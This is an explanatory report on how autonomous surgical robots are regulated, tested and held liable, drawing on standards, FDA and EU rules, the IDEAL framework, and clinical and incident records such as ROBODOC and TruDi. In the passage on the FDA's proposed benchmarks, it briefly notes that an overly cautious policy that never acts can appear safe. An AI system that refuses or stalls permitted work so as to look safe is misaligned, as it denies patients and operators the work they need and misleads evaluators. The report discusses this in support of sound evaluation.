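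- **Integrity of information.** A fault in the information that the surgeon needs, such as a frozen endoscope picture, must not create an unacceptable risk.
- **Integrity of motion control.** A fault in the control of the instrument must not create one either. With a teleoperated robot, the operator has to watch the movement continuously, and the machine has to stop quickly when told to.

The standard's other requirements deal with practical dangers. The surgeon looks at the endoscope picture and cannot see the robot's arms outside the patient, so the standard allows an assistant or nurse to watch them and react. Developers must consider whether high-frequency current for cutting tissue could leak into a neighbouring instrument or disturb the robot's electronics, and whether a sterile drape could make the motors overheat. One annex gives equations for the time and distance the whole system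 needs to stop.

These requirements would have been relevant to several faults in the experiments. In a live pig, a stall froze the instrument readings for 3.7 minutes, a failure of both information and motion control. The kidney robot's software stop halted the arms but left the needle's current on, which is the kind of interaction between devices that the standard requires developers to examine.

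Chinzei also says the first edition omits methods for testing accuracy, requirements for image guidance, and requirements specific to robots with some autonomy. He argued that the field needed more experience before a mandatory standard covered autonomy. The IEC's separate report on autonomy, TR 60601-4-1, is advisory. The IEC concluded in 2017 that the general standards were a suitable basis for handling the hazards, but that medical equipment standards did not fully address higher degrees of autonomy.

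A second edition of IEC 80601-2-77 is in draft. According to ISO's *Medical electrical equipment*, the draft is out for a 12-week vote by ISO members, and according to DIN's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), the German public could comment until 28 August 2026. The Estonian listing, EVS's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), gives a scope statement almost the same as the previous one. It adds an explicit exclusion for radiotherapy equipment and a note about planning and visualisation during surgery, but does not mention autonomy or learned software.

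A developer could therefore follow all these standards and still have to decide how many kinds of tissue to test, what failure rate is acceptable, how to recognise a scene unlike the training data and how to measure whether a supervisor is effective. Following the standards is good evidence that a fixed program will do what its designers intended, but with a learned policy it mostly shows that the rest of the machine is sound.

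### Changing a policy after clearance

The FDA usually reviews one fixed version of a device, and an important change can require a new application. Developers of learned policies will want to retrain them often, as they collect more recordings or find new faults. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve some future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. If a later change follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective, the developer does not need another application.

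The FDA's *Recent Final Medical Device Guidance Documents* lists the final guidance on these plans for AI devices under the date 18 August 2025. The guidance recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the planned changes, the methods for making and testing each one, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use. The guidance is not binding, but developers can learn from it what reviewers expect.

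A plan for a gallbladder robot might allow retraining on recordings from new hospitals if the new version does at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of closed-loop tests. Adding appendix removal would be a new use and need a new application. The changes the rabbit team made between its tests on dead animals and those on live ones would also be hard to fit into a plan, because the team retrained the policy from scratch and replaced a mechanical cutter with an electrified dissector.

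The choice of test is the most important part of such a plan. In the rabbit study's comparison of retrained image networks, the version with the lowest offline error broke the limit at the incision in 69% of simulated runs. A plan that approved any update with a lower offline error would have approved that version without FDA review. A plan for a surgical policy should therefore require the updated policy to operate the robot on previously unseen tissue, and set a minimum number of trials large enough to detect a dangerous decline.

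### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

Generative AI produces new content, such as text or images, rather than choosing from a fixed list of answers. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it and asked for comments by 19 October. The FDA's page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not draft guidance and does not change policy. The page also leaves open whether the paper's ideas would need new legislation.

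The paper's framework grades each function of a device on two axes, how independently it acts and the harm a wrong output could cause. Independence ranges from giving neutral information, through directing someone to act and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. In one example described in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks lower than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if the software does both autonomously. The next table applies the axes to surgery.

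| Function | Independence | Harm from an error |
|---|---|---|
| Marking on the screen where an instrument left the picture | Neutral information | Usually limited |
| Moving the endoscope to follow an instrument | Action under supervision | Usually limited, but the endoscope can touch the bowel |
| Clipping and cutting the cystic duct while a surgeon watches | Action under supervision | Severe |
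| Operating near Mars with no surgeon on board | Fully autonomous | Severe |

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), an adviser on medical device regulation, compares the axes with ISO 14971. Lenz reasons that harm becomes more likely as oversight decreases, so independence stands for probability and the other axis for severity. The first step conflicts with the IEC's report on autonomy, according to which a higher degree of autonomy does not necessarily mean a higher risk. Chinzei calls this one of the report's most important messages. The chance of injury depends on how often the machine makes a mistake and how often a person catches it, and independence affects only the second. A highly independent robot that makes very few errors could be safer than one that makes many errors under a distracted supervisor, so the axes can show how much evidence a robot needs but not how safe it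 is.

*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, says the FDA does not explain how the grid relates to device classes I, II and III, or state how much testing each region of the grid would require.

### A licensing examination for software

The FDA's proposed assessment borrows from how doctors qualify. It starts with benchmarking, a set of repeatable tests outside the clinic. Innolitics lists ten elements, covering safe behaviour, clinical skill, performance across different conditions and patients, and, for software that acts in several steps, planning and recovery from errors. That last element includes stopping for a person's approval before an irreversible action, as the kidney robot did before each cut. The tests also penalise excessive caution, which would matter for surgical policies too, because a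 policy that never closes the robot's jaws on the tissue can look safe.

The second stage, clinical confirmation, could take five forms: running the software on past patients' data, running it silently during real care, trying it with actors who play patients, having clinicians judge its handling of real cases, or a prospective study. Under the paper's proposal, not every device would need a prospective study. That may be reasonable for software that gives advice, because a clinician can compare its answer with what happened. For a surgical policy, the first two forms would measure little more than offline error, because the surgeon would be moving the instruments. Phantoms, animal organs and live animals would have to take the place of the actors used to test a chatbot.

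Other ideas in the paper suit surgery better. The assessment covers the finished device, not the general-purpose model inside it, so the developer of a robot built on GR00T-H could not rely on that model's scores. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that the FDA may sometimes treat the clinician and the software as a single unit for testing. That is the right approach for a robot whose safety depends on a supervisor, although the surgeon's contribution to the result also needs to be measured separately.

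The most disputed proposal would let some devices reach the market with less certainty about their benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, strongly favours this because a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring continues as conditions change. Lenz doubts it will happen often, since the FDA has been reluctant to use a similar option it has had for years.

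Monitoring a robot in clinical use is a poor substitute for testing it beforehand when the harm is rare and permanent. Suppose a robot injures 1% of patients instead of the expected 0.3%. It would injure about three people in its first 300 operations. A robot with the expected rate would injure three or more about 6% of the time, so even after three injuries the monitors could not be confident that the rate was higher than expected. They could act sooner by tracking warning signs, such as rejected plans and interventions by the surgeon, but only if those signs predicted injuries.

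### Would the paper apply to a surgical policy?

The answer depends partly on how the robot's control policy works. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, defined generative AI as models that imitate the structure of their input data to produce synthetic content such as text, images and video. A policy that only outputs instrument movements does not fit this definition well, and neither does SRT-H's high-level policy, because it chooses its corrections from a fixed list. A robot that wrote its own surgical plan in words, or generated video predicting the next few seconds to decide how to move, would fit much better.

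There is no clear regulatory precedent for devices that use generative AI. The Congressional Research Service found none among those the FDA had authorised by June 2026, and MedTech Dive reported in September that no device on the market used the technology in a regulated way. Innolitics counts one, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, but it is a conversational system that does not move surgical instruments, and Innolitics says its medical decisions follow a fixed protocol.

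The boundary between generative and other models should not matter much for patients, because two robots that clip the same artery can cause the same injury whichever kind they use. Innolitics quotes the FDA's principle that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". The paper's two axes would be useful for any learned policy, even one outside the paper's formal scope.

### Has the guidance on surgical robots appeared?

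The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists robotically-assisted surgical devices under the heading "Under Construction". The agency works on topics under this heading only as resources permit. The topic is not on either of the two lists of documents that the agency intended to publish that fiscal year, which ended on 30 September. The FDA's list of recent final guidance, whose latest entry dates from December 2025, includes no document on surgical robots.

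There is no final guidance on surgical robots yet, so developers have to combine more general documents. The FDA has published guidance on judging the credibility of computer simulations, on animal studies, and on machines that automatically adjust treatment in response to a patient's condition. A robot that can connect to the internet also needs a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses. None of these documents sets a limit on how often an autonomous robot may make an error such as clipping the wrong tube.

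### The European Union

In the EU, most medical devices go through review by a notified body, a company that a national government authorises and the manufacturer pays. The Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Teleoperated surgical robots are usually in class IIb. An autonomous robot could fall into class III, which includes treatment devices with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device treats the patient. The regulation gives closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators as examples. A robot that identifies an artery and then cuts it arguably meets this criterion too. Class III devices get closer review and usually need a clinical investigation, which requires permission from each country involved and a favourable ethical review.

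The AI Act adds a second set of duties for high-risk AI. This category includes AI that is part of a medical device requiring a notified body's review, which would include any autonomous surgical robot. The developer must document its training data, keep automatic records of the system's operation and show that the system is accurate and robust. It must also design the system so that a person can understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much and stop it safely. These duties are more specific about supervision than the US rules, but they set no minimum for how many errors a supervisor must catch. Like the American plans, the Act lets a developer describe future changes in advance so that they do not count as a new system.

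These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, delayed them until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices. Surgical robots remain subject to the Medical Device Regulation in the meantime. The European Commission has also proposed reducing the overlap between the two laws, so that the AI Act's high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices.

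### The United Kingdom and China

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees devices, and approved bodies do the job that notified bodies do in the EU. A developer must notify the MHRA at least 60 days before a trial of an unapproved device, and the agency can object. The British rules are based on an older EU directive that lacked the clause for devices with a built-in diagnostic function, so a robot in class III in the EU might be in class IIb in Britain. Britain also accepts devices that carry the EU's CE mark, so many manufacturers will design their evidence for the EU. Since 2024, the MHRA has run the AI Airlock, in which companies and regulators work through the problems of testing new medical AI before it reaches the market.

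In China, the National Medical Products Administration reviews high-risk devices, and surgical robots that control instruments are normally in its highest risk class. Developers usually have to provide laboratory test results from a qualified institution as well as clinical evidence. In July 2025, the agency announced measures to speed up advanced devices, including medical robots and AI.

China's 2022 guideline on AI devices treats retraining on new data as a major change, which needs a fresh review, if it alters the device's measured performance by a statistically significant amount. A developer can easily stay below this threshold by running a small test. If the old policy succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts and the new one in 15 of 20, the difference would not be statistically significant, even though the new policy failed five times as often. It would be safer to make the developer show that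 performance has not fallen by more than a stated margin.

### Who is liable when the robot injures someone?

If a patient is injured, the surgeon can be liable for careless treatment, the hospital for poor training, maintenance or staffing, and the maker for a defective product or inadequate warnings. With a teleoperated robot, lawyers can usually ask whether the surgeon moved the instrument badly or the machine failed to follow a correct command, but that question is harder to answer when the robot acts autonomously.

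If the kidney robot's screen showed a plainly wrong picture and the surgeon approved the cut anyway, the surgeon would be at least partly to blame. If the error in the tumour's position were too small for the surgeon to notice, the case against the maker would be stronger. A hospital that had never trained the surgeon to check the picture could share the blame.

In the United States, whether a patient can sue a device's manufacturer can depend on how the FDA let the device onto the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed state-law claims over the design and warnings of a device cleared by comparison with an older one. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it barred most such claims against devices with premarket approval, because the FDA had already approved their design and warnings. The most autonomous robots probably need premarket approval, so patients they injure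 could have fewer claims against the manufacturer and more reason to sue the surgeon. Shifting liability to the surgeon is hard to defend if the surgeon could not have prevented the injury.

Hospitals also have a claim to information. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), Washington State's highest court ruled that the manufacturer of the da Vinci robot had a duty to warn the hospital that bought it as well as the surgeon who used it. The case followed a patient's injuries during a prostate operation with the robot. Useful warnings about an autonomous robot would include the anatomy absent from its training data and the faults that supervisors tend to miss.

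European and Chinese law make it easier for patients to claim from someone other than the surgeon. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products sold from 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. A court can presume a product was defective if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove. A maker can also be liable for a fault introduced by an update under its control. China's Civil Code lets a patient injured by a defective device claim from either the manufacturer or the hospital. If the hospital pays, it can recover the money from the manufacturer if the manufacturer was responsible.

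All these systems depend on knowing what happened in the seconds before an injury, so a surgical robot should record its camera images, the policy's outputs, each alarm, the software version and every change of control between the policy and the surgeon. Because the manufacturer may be the defendant, the hospital and an independent investigator also need access to that record.

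## What do robots already used on patients show?

Once researchers have permission to try a robot on patients, they still have to decide how many to treat first, what to measure and when to compare the robot with ordinary surgery. Surgical researchers have a framework for this called IDEAL, which stands for idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* that surgery needs its own framework because the result of an operation depends on the surgeon's skill. Surgeons also often change the technique and equipment during the first cases, whereas a drug usually stays the same throughout its trials.

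### The IDEAL stages

The first version of IDEAL appeared in 2009. A 2019 update added a stage for work before the first patient, and in 2024 an international panel published a version for surgical robots. The table takes the number of patients from *The IDEAL framework in neurosurgery*, the duties in the first stages from *Challenges and potential solutions to the evaluation, monitoring, and regulation*, and the advice on robots that contain AI from *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* (Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026).

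| Stage | Patients | What the developer and surgeons should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, preclinical | None | Test the AI on its own, then in computer simulations and simulators |
| 1, idea | Fewer than ten, highly selected | Tell the hospital about the plan, and report failures as well as successes |
| 2a, development | A few, selected | Register a protocol before recruiting, stating who is eligible, how the operation works and what counts as a good result |
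| 2b, exploration | Groups at several hospitals | Agree on which patients, procedures and measurements a full trial should cover |
| 3, assessment | Enough for a fair comparison | Compare the robot with a suitable alternative, preferably at random |
| 4, long-term study | Everyone treated | Monitor performance in ordinary use |

Versius, a teleoperated robot, shows how the early stages work. In *Prospective development study of the Versius Surgical System*, surgeons used it to operate on the throat through the mouth. They treated benign disease before cancer, described the cases in order, and told the manufacturer about problems with the instruments. By the end they had a settled method that other hospitals could test. An autonomous robot could follow a similar path, starting with low-risk tasks such as fetching gauze.

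*Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms* found that most platforms had reached only stages 0 to 2b, and that only Intuitive's had been through the full evaluation. The IDEAL team attributes this to competition between manufacturers, which can drive hospitals to adopt robots early. AI for robotic surgery was further behind. *Intraoperative Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Surgery* reviewed 129 studies published between 2010 and May 2022, all at stage 0.

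### Evaluating a robot that keeps changing

A robot with learned software can change long after surgeons have settled on a technique. IDEAL Collaboration's *The IDEAL Robotics Colloquium* (2024), which announces the 2024 guidance, argues that AI and growing autonomy make current static methods of evaluation "redundant", so evaluation will have to be continuous. University of Oxford's *New guidance published to aid researchers evaluating surgical robots* says more mildly that current methods are unlikely to keep up. If a randomised trial takes three years and the developer updates the software every six months, hospitals could be using software six versions newer than the one the trial began with by the time the results appear.

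"Redundant" is still too strong, because nobody can interpret a comparison if the robot changes partway through it. Saini, Jassar and colleagues (2026), in *From scanner to scalpel*, propose a better solution for AI in radiology and image-guided brain surgery. In their version of IDEAL, the developer locks the software for the stage 3 comparison and takes each major update back to an appropriate earlier stage. Before long-term use begins, the team also sets the conditions for stopping use of the software or returning to the previous version. Under these rules, a policy retrained from scratch, like the rabbit team's, would probably have to return to stage 0.

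Saini and colleagues also drop the fixed patient numbers, because a program may have been trained on millions of past records and still have no evidence from live use. They base the size of each study on the program's purpose, how common the outcome is and how precise the answer needs to be.

Guzman and colleagues, writing for an American society of keyhole surgeons, warn that good technical scores may not lead to better results for patients. For software that highlights anatomy during gallbladder removal, they want evidence of fewer bile duct injuries as well as accurate recognition. For autonomous systems, they recommend multi-phase trials, compulsory registries and automatic shutdown triggers. But their table gives the minimum number of procedures only as "X", and they list Versius and MIRA, both teleoperated, as examples of the highest-risk group. Their scheme therefore does not show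 how much more evidence a robot should need when it makes its own decisions.

### What should the first patient be told?

The question of consent becomes harder when a surgeon cannot explain the robot's choices. Hamlyn Symposium's *The role and risks of AI in the future of surgical robotics* asks whether consent becomes "more procedural than truly informed" if surgeons cannot explain what the system is doing, how uncertain it is and how it can fail. Nobody can yet give a full account of why a neural network chose a particular movement. Patients can still make an informed choice without one, much as they do with a drug whose mechanism is unclear, if they know what the robot will do and how it has failed before. A surgeon should tell the first patients:

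- which steps the robot will carry out by itself;
- how many people it has operated on, even if the answer is none, and how its animal tests went, including the failures;
- that serious but uncommon harms may not have appeared yet;
- who will take over if the robot fails, and whether that person has practised doing so;
- what results ordinary surgery would offer, and that the patient is free to choose it;
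- whether the surgeon or hospital has a financial interest in the robot.

Numbers are more useful to patients than words like "promising". If the rabbit robot were used on its first patient in its present form, the surgeon could tell the patient that the robot had completed three of four operations on live rabbits, that a surgeon had finished the fourth by hand, and that it had never operated on a person. Some patients will refuse, as some withdrew from the Chinese telesurgery trial.

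In 2006, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided a case about ROBODOC, a robot that mills the thigh bone for hip replacements. The court ruled that a surgeon using a new method must tell the patient that it may carry unknown risks. The patient still lost the case, because the harm she suffered was nerve damage, and the surgeon had warned her about that.

### ROBODOC, from dogs to randomised trials

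Some artificial hips have a metal stem that sits in the thigh bone without cement, so the cavity cut for it has to fit closely. Surgeons usually shape the cavity with hand-held rasps, which can leave gaps or crack the bone. In the 1980s, the surgeon William Bargar and the veterinarian Howard Paul began working with IBM on a robot that would mill the cavity to a plan made from a scan. They tested it on 26 pet dogs that needed new hips, and in November 1992 it operated on its first human patient, in Sacramento, California. Ten patients took part in the first feasibility study.

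*Primary and Revision Total Hip Replacement Using the Robodoc System* (Bargar, Bauer and Börner, 1998) reported a controlled American trial of 136 hip replacements. The implants fitted better in the robot group. The thigh bone cracked in three of the conventional operations and none of the robotic ones, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

German hospitals started using ROBODOC in 1994, well before it could be sold in the United States. *Comparison of Robotic-Assisted and Manual Implantation of a Primary Total Hip Replacement* (Honl et al., 2003) reports a later randomised German trial with 154 patients.

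| Result | ROBODOC | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 74 | 80 |
| Robot failed and surgeon finished by hand | 13 (18%) | not applicable |
| Average operating time | 107 min | 82 min |
| Average difference in leg length | 0.18 cm | 0.96 cm |
| Hip dislocated afterwards | 11 of 61 | 3 of 80 |
| Further surgery for repeated dislocation or a marked limp | 8 | 0 |

The robot placed the implants more accurately, but its patients had worse outcomes on measures that mattered more to them, including more dislocations. A difference in dislocations this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. In every repeat operation for dislocation, the surgeons found a torn tendon in the gluteus medius, a muscle that steadies the hip. The robot needed a clear path to the bone, and the muscle lay close to that path. Tests of how precisely the robot could mill a cavity would not have revealed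 the problem. The dislocation figures cover only the operations the robot completed, and leave out 13 patients whose operations the surgeon had to finish by hand.

Results like these depend on surgical technique as well as the machine. In *A Comparison between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Implantation of Cementless Total Hip Arthroplasty*, Nakamura and colleagues (2010) randomised 146 hips in Japan. After five years, the two groups had similar hip scores, and leg length was more consistent with the robot.

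The FDA cleared ROBODOC for hip replacement in 2008, almost 16 years after it was first used on a patient. The agency cleared its successor, the TSolution One, for knee replacement in 2019, after an American trial with 115 patients. Lee and colleagues say that the first surgical robot the FDA cleared was AESOP, an arm that held the endoscope, in 1993. Zhang and colleagues call ROBODOC the first FDA-approved surgical robot, but its 2008 clearance supports Lee and colleagues.

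### Why bone was easier

ROBODOC took years to validate even though it had several advantages over a robot such as SRT-H. Surgeons could clamp the thigh bone to the machine, and a sensor stopped the cutter if the bone moved. The robot did not have to recognise anything during the cut. Only the planned shape changed between patients, so engineers could test the same software on plastic bones, cadavers and dogs.

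The result was also easy to check. A scan after the operation shows where the implant sits, and the surgeon can compare this with the plan to within a millimetre or so. Separating a gallbladder from the liver has no equivalent plan, because the correct path depends on what the surgeon finds. Stopping partway through milling a bone is also fairly safe, whereas stopping after cutting an artery but before closing it creates an emergency. In Honl and colleagues' trial, surgeons could finish all 13 interrupted operations with ordinary tools.

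Newer bone robots have the same advantages. *AI-driven perioperative risk stratification and complication management in craniomaxillofacial surgery* describes a dental robot that plans the position, angle and depth of implants from a scan, tracks small head movements with an infrared camera, and then drills the jaw and places the implants. *Robot-assisted spinal surgery* describes autonomous tasks in spinal surgery as narrow, structured and supervised. One research robot has removed part of a vertebra, but only in cadavers.

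### Prostates and hair

The AquaBeam robot uses a water jet to remove soft tissue in patients. *WATER* (Gilling, Barber and colleagues, 2018) compared it with the standard operation for an enlarged prostate, in which a surgeon cuts the tissue away with an electrified loop. The trial randomised 181 men, about two-thirds of them to the robot, and did not tell them which treatment they had received. Six months later, symptoms had improved about equally in both groups. Lasting side effects or more serious complications affected 26% of the men treated with the robot and 42% of the others. Removing the tissue took 4 minutes with the robot and 27 with the loop, but the whole operation took about as long either way.

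This is much stronger evidence than any autonomous keyhole robot has, but the task avoids most of the difficulties of operating on soft tissue. The surgeon draws the boundary on a live ultrasound image once the patient is in position, so the plan matches the organ as it lies at that moment. The prostate moves little, the cutting takes minutes, and the robot doesn't need to tell one structure from another.

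Patients are awake and may move their heads while the ARTAS robot works. Lee and colleagues describe how it tracks each hair follicle, adjusts for the movement and lines up the tool at the best angle. A mistake does little harm, since a damaged follicle means the loss of one graft. With biopsy robots such as the Mona Lisa, choosing a needle's path automatically is harder than following one. According to *Robot-assisted biopsy a bibliometric analysis of global trends, hotspots, and emerging frontiers*, the first use of one automatic path planner in patients showed that its formula for ranking paths needed more work before routine use.

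### A programmed robot in the aorta

An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst. Surgeons often treat aneurysms in the aorta by pushing a stent graft, a folded fabric tube with a metal frame, up from the groin and opening it inside the bulge. *Unleashing the Potential* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that carried out much of this operation automatically in four patients in Shanghai in 2022.

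Planning software measured the route on each patient's scan, and the surgeon chose the graft and set the target points. The team converted the distances into a list of movements, such as advancing the graft at 10 mm per second until it was close to the target, then at 1 mm per second. The surgeon had to press a button before each step and could take over at any time. The robot stopped if the resistance exceeded 2 newtons.

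All four operations succeeded, and scans showed no leaks around the grafts. The patients had no major complications during six months of follow-up. However, four successes are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%, and the team had chosen patients without awkwardly shaped arteries. A surgeon also did some of the delicate work, moving each new device to its starting point and threading the wire into the graft's second leg by hand. The reported lack of extra manual intervention therefore applies only to the automatic steps.

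Liang and colleagues report that automatic control reduced the average operating time from 180 minutes to 128, but the first figure comes from earlier operations on patients, in which a surgeon steered the robot, and the second from automatic operations on silicone models. Automatic operations on four patients took 110 minutes on average, but these were different patients from the earlier ones, treated after the team had gained experience with the robot. Liang and colleagues also suggest that the surgeon's experience mattered less, because doctors with varying experience supervised the four operations. However, an experienced doctor had planned all of them, and four cases are too few to separate one surgeon's results from another's.

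The study's registration number indicates that the team registered it in 2024, two years after the operations. IDEAL recommends registering a protocol before recruiting patients, so that readers can tell whether the researchers changed their measures after seeing the results.

The larger record from heart procedures is more mixed. Liang and colleagues cite studies of the CorPath GRX robot in which people had to help by hand in 5.9% to 7.4% of cases. When the robot's automated movements were used, the rate sometimes exceeded 15%. The studies covered different patients, so the automation may not have caused the increase, but it did not remove the need for a person who could take over.

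### Has a learned policy operated on a person?

No learned policy appears to have cut, clipped or sewn inside a person in a published trial. The Shanghai robot followed programmed movements, as did ROBODOC and the AquaBeam. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a July 2026 review of robots in medical care, gives no example of a learned policy operating on a patient. Its example of autonomous soft-tissue surgery is STAR, which was tested in pigs.

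The nearest example in the review is a robot that scans the thyroid gland with ultrasound, using reinforcement learning to help find the gland. It moved the probe over people's necks while staff watched, and its images were nearly as good as those taken by clinicians. This shows that partly learned movement can work on living people of different shapes, but the probe stays on the skin, and a poor movement usually means only that the scan has to be repeated.

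Eye surgeons are also starting to use robots with learned software. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Research Leads to World’s First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* (2025) reports the first human trial of a Horizon Surgical Systems robot, with a surgeon controlling it from a console. ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* says that AI identifies the tissues inside the eye and helps guide the arms safely, and that better predictions are making more automation possible. The trial tests the surgeon, the robot and its image analysis together, so its results will be weak evidence of how well the software could operate alone.

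### Ten thousand incident reports

Hospitals and manufacturers send the FDA reports of injuries, deaths and malfunctions involving medical devices. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) analysed 10,624 such reports from 2000 to 2013 about surgical robots, almost all of them teleoperated. Of these, 144 described deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions, and the rest fit none of these categories.

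| Problem | Share of all reports |
|---|---|
| Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into the patient | 14.7% |
| Electricity arced from an instrument | 10.5% |
| An instrument moved or acted unintentionally | 8.6% |
| The system reported an error | 5% |
| The picture failed or degraded | 2.6% |

In about one report in ten, the team had to interrupt the operation to restart the robot, switch to another method or postpone the surgery. An autonomous robot would have all these faults too, because they come from the hardware, and some would be more dangerous without a surgeon at the controls. For example, an autonomous robot may keep moving after its video freezes, when a surgeon would stop.

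The reports can reveal that a fault exists, but not how often it happens. Hospitals do not report every incident, and several reports may describe the same one. Reports often lack detail and do not establish that the device caused the harm. Dividing reports by operations therefore gives only a rate of reporting. Alemzadeh and colleagues did this and found about 83 reports of injury or death per 100,000 operations from 2007 onwards. Mullens and colleagues found about 720 bile duct injuries needing surgical repair per 100,000 older Americans who had their gallbladders removed with a teleoperated robot. The groups differ, but the main reason for the gap is probably that hospitals treat most such injuries as surgical complications and do not report them as device problems.

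That distinction would not work for an autonomous robot. If the robot clips the wrong tube, its motors and sensors may all have worked correctly, so staff might not record a malfunction. Regulators would need hospitals to report when a robot acts on the wrong target or a surgeon intervenes, as well as when parts break.

### AI in a sinus navigation system

The most serious public allegations about AI in surgery concern the TruDi Navigation System, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head but doesn't move anything itself. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that TruDi would use machine learning to identify parts of the anatomy and calculate a path between two points. A Reuters investigation, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), compared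 the FDA reports from before and after the change.

TruDi was the subject of eight reports in its roughly three years on the market without AI, one of them about an injury. From late 2021 to November 2025, there were at least 100 reports, and at least ten people were injured. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. In one, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes, allegedly after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, and both are suing. One lawsuit claims that Acclarent accepted a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology.

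Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" connecting TruDi or its AI with the injuries. It says the reports show only that a TruDi was in use when something went wrong. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims.

The rise from about three reports a year to 25 is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the AI made surgery more dangerous. If surgeons used TruDi about nine times as often after the change, the number of reports per operation would have stayed the same. Lawsuits and publicity can also prompt more reports. A navigation system without AI can show an instrument in the wrong place if it is poorly matched to the patient's scan, and the same kind of registration error can affect a bone-milling robot.

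The lawsuits also raise a question about consent. The same surgeon performed both operations that led to strokes. According to a federal database, he received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent up to 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. His lawyer said he could not comment because of patient privacy and the ongoing litigation. A patient deciding whether to accept a new device could reasonably want to know about the payments, though they do not show that the surgeon did anything wrong.

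Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of products that use AI. At least 115 described problems with software, algorithms or programming. Makers may reach a different conclusion when they investigate a report. Sixteen reports described Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors missing abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one and that no patient was harmed. It would not fully explain what had happened in each case.

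Recalls are somewhat firmer evidence, because they involve a confirmed problem with a product. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. This suggests that testing before launch misses faults that appear soon afterwards, but it is only indirect evidence about surgical robots, because most AI devices analyse images or signals.

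Finding those faults also takes people who understand the software. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that one of the agency's main units for assessing medical AI lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in early 2025. The US health department replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product. Investigators would need the recordings from each operation and the number of operations performed with each software version to find out whether TruDi's AI contributed to the injuries.
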